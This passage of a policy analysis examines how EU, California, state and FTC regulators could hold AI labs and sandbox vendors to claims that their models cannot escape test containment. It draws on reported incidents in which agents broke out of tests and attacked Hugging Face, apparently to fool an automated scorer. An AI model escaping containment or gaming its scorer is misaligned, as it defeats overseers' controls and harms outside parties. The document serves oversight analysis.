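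The Commission first used these powers within weeks of the summer's incidents, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first requests include a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Containment vendors make nearly the same claim. The Commission would learn little from a plain "yes" unless the lab also had to specify the boundary, the attacker, the configuration and the excluded channels.

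The Commission may struggle to check the answers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps them. The Commission has described its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary and has sought outside contractors to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

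The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, rather than models. It places hypervisors and container runtimes in a class that normally needs an outside assessment. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and with security updates for a stated period. These later requirements would help with several failures described earlier, such as incomplete patches and defaults that run commands without a sandbox, but they don't require proof that nothing can bypass the product. The Act mostly leaves out services that run entirely in the cloud, so it may not cover a hosted sandbox even though it would cover the same software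 sold for a customer's own servers.

### Does the AI Act reach a test that escapes?

In early December 2026, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had already judged the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient, but nobody had found that either company broke the law.

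The companies have a serious defence because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which appears in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Both statements come from a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

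The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on where its effects occur. The Act withdraws the exemption for "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. That definition does not fit a test that was supposed to stay inside the laboratory or simulation very well.

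The Commission may have a better argument about the roughly 5% of agents in the attack on Hugging Face that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was publicly available by the time Wijk and colleagues published their report in August. If it was already on the market when the attack took place, the exemption for models not yet on the market would be hard to apply to those agents. The exemption would still protect the unreleased model behind the other 95%, and OpenAI could argue that its test version of Sol, with some safeguards off, was a separate research use. So a court might reach different conclusions about agents that took part in the same attack.

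This also matters to ordinary buyers. If the exemption covers escapes from tests, the Commission will have much less power over the hacking evaluations where most of this year's reported failures occurred. It could still investigate the same weaknesses in a model that customers use.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the largest AI models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These companies must send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The requirements cover the period before a model's release, which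 the EU's exemption may leave uncovered.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

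Under SB 53, a lab that published "our models cannot leave the test environment" as part of its case on catastrophic risk would need reasonable grounds for the claim. Evidence that it had ignored an alert would make it much harder for the lab to argue that it acted in good faith. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The rule would usually not cover a claim that an office assistant cannot leak a customer's files, or a company that sells sandboxes but does not train a frontier model.

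Even the Hugging Face break-in does not fit easily into SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. Most categories require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that agents seemed motivated mainly to fool an automated scorer and rarely to deceive humans. Lawyers could dispute whether tricking the developer's scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

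### State attorneys general

In August, without waiting for AI-specific laws, 15 US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve evidence, protect employees who report problems, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the incident may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws.

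Alabama then issued a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes 16 requests. It requires OpenAI to describe every safety measure used in the tests and hand over the related documents. OpenAI must also identify every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce records of other intrusions by its agents. The list is a good model for outside reviewers because the answers would show whether OpenAI's staff had doubts about the containment, and whether the break-in at Hugging Face was part of a pattern, a question the METR and Redwood agreement had excluded.

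California served its own subpoena on 29 September in a formal investigation of the incident (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November it sued the company, alleging that its safety claims were deceptive and that its models could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Delaware has also subpoenaed OpenAI. Its justice department had approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). These are investigations and allegations, so they do not yet establish anything about OpenAI's containment.

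### Federal action on unsupported security claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most experience with the kind of promise vendors make about containment. US law on deceptive advertising requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A vendor that advertises "cannot be bypassed" and commissions its first serious test a year later has tested too late, even if the test goes well.

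In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about its AI-powered security scanners, which it had marketed to schools as able to detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC said one scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. The settlement prohibited unsupported claims about what the scanners could detect and let some schools cancel their contracts. Sandbox vendors make much the same promise, to stop everything dangerous while letting useful things through, and customers can't easily test either promise themselves.

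The FTC's case against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, was about isolation. It alleged that GoDaddy had advertised reasonable security while failing to keep software patched, monitor properly for threats or separate its shared hosting from less secure systems. Intruders broke in several times between 2019 and 2022. Under an order that became final in 2025, GoDaddy must run a proper security programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years. It was enough for the FTC to allege that the company's practices fell well short of what it told customers, without showing that isolation was impossible to break.

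On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. With both marketing and incident records, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

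That comparison may be harder to make for the incidents themselves. Agents in an internal test hacked Hugging Face, and a promise about a commercial product doesn't necessarily cover a research environment. The FTC would have a simpler case against a vendor whose customers lost data through a route the vendor had said did not exist.

### What each outsider can check

The three kinds of outsider see different parts of the same claim. The table uses the five subclaims from the earlier allowlist case. The middle column assumes a reviewer whom the lab has invited and given a broad scope, which METR and Redwood did not have.

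| Subclaim | Customer's auditor | Reviewer invited by the lab | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routes:** all traffic goes to the proxy | Can run connection and DNS tests from its own sandboxes, but may not see the full design | Can compare the design with the live network | Can demand the design and records of past leaks, but needs experts to notice a missing route |
| **Decisions:** the proxy forwards only permitted traffic | Can send forbidden requests, and read the code if it is open source | Can read private code and proofs, and run the proof checker | Can demand test results and ask experts to assess them |
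| **Tampering:** the agent cannot change its limits | Can hire a red team if the contract allows attacks | Can attack with unreleased models and full knowledge of the system | Can demand patch records, alerts and staff complaints |
| **Settings:** the evidence matches the running system | Can check its own settings every day | Sees the settings during the visit | Can reconstruct past settings if the company kept records |
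| **Completeness:** no other way out exists | Knows its own shared folders and connected services | Can find internal services, such as a package server | Can ask about similar incidents at several companies |

A customer's auditor can test the system the customer runs. If the customer has its own package service and shared folders, these tests are often more relevant than anything a regulator could learn. But the auditor's rights come almost entirely from the contract. A buyer that wants to attack the sandbox, read earlier red-team findings or hear about network changes should negotiate those rights before it signs, because afterwards the vendor can refuse and send its SOC 2 report instead.

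Regulators usually step in after something has gone wrong, and they may take years to reach a conclusion. But only they can force a company to disclose records it would rather keep private, including warnings it ignored. Those records could show that the company had no reasonable basis for claiming that its containment cannot be bypassed, but not that the next version of its sandbox will contain the AI.
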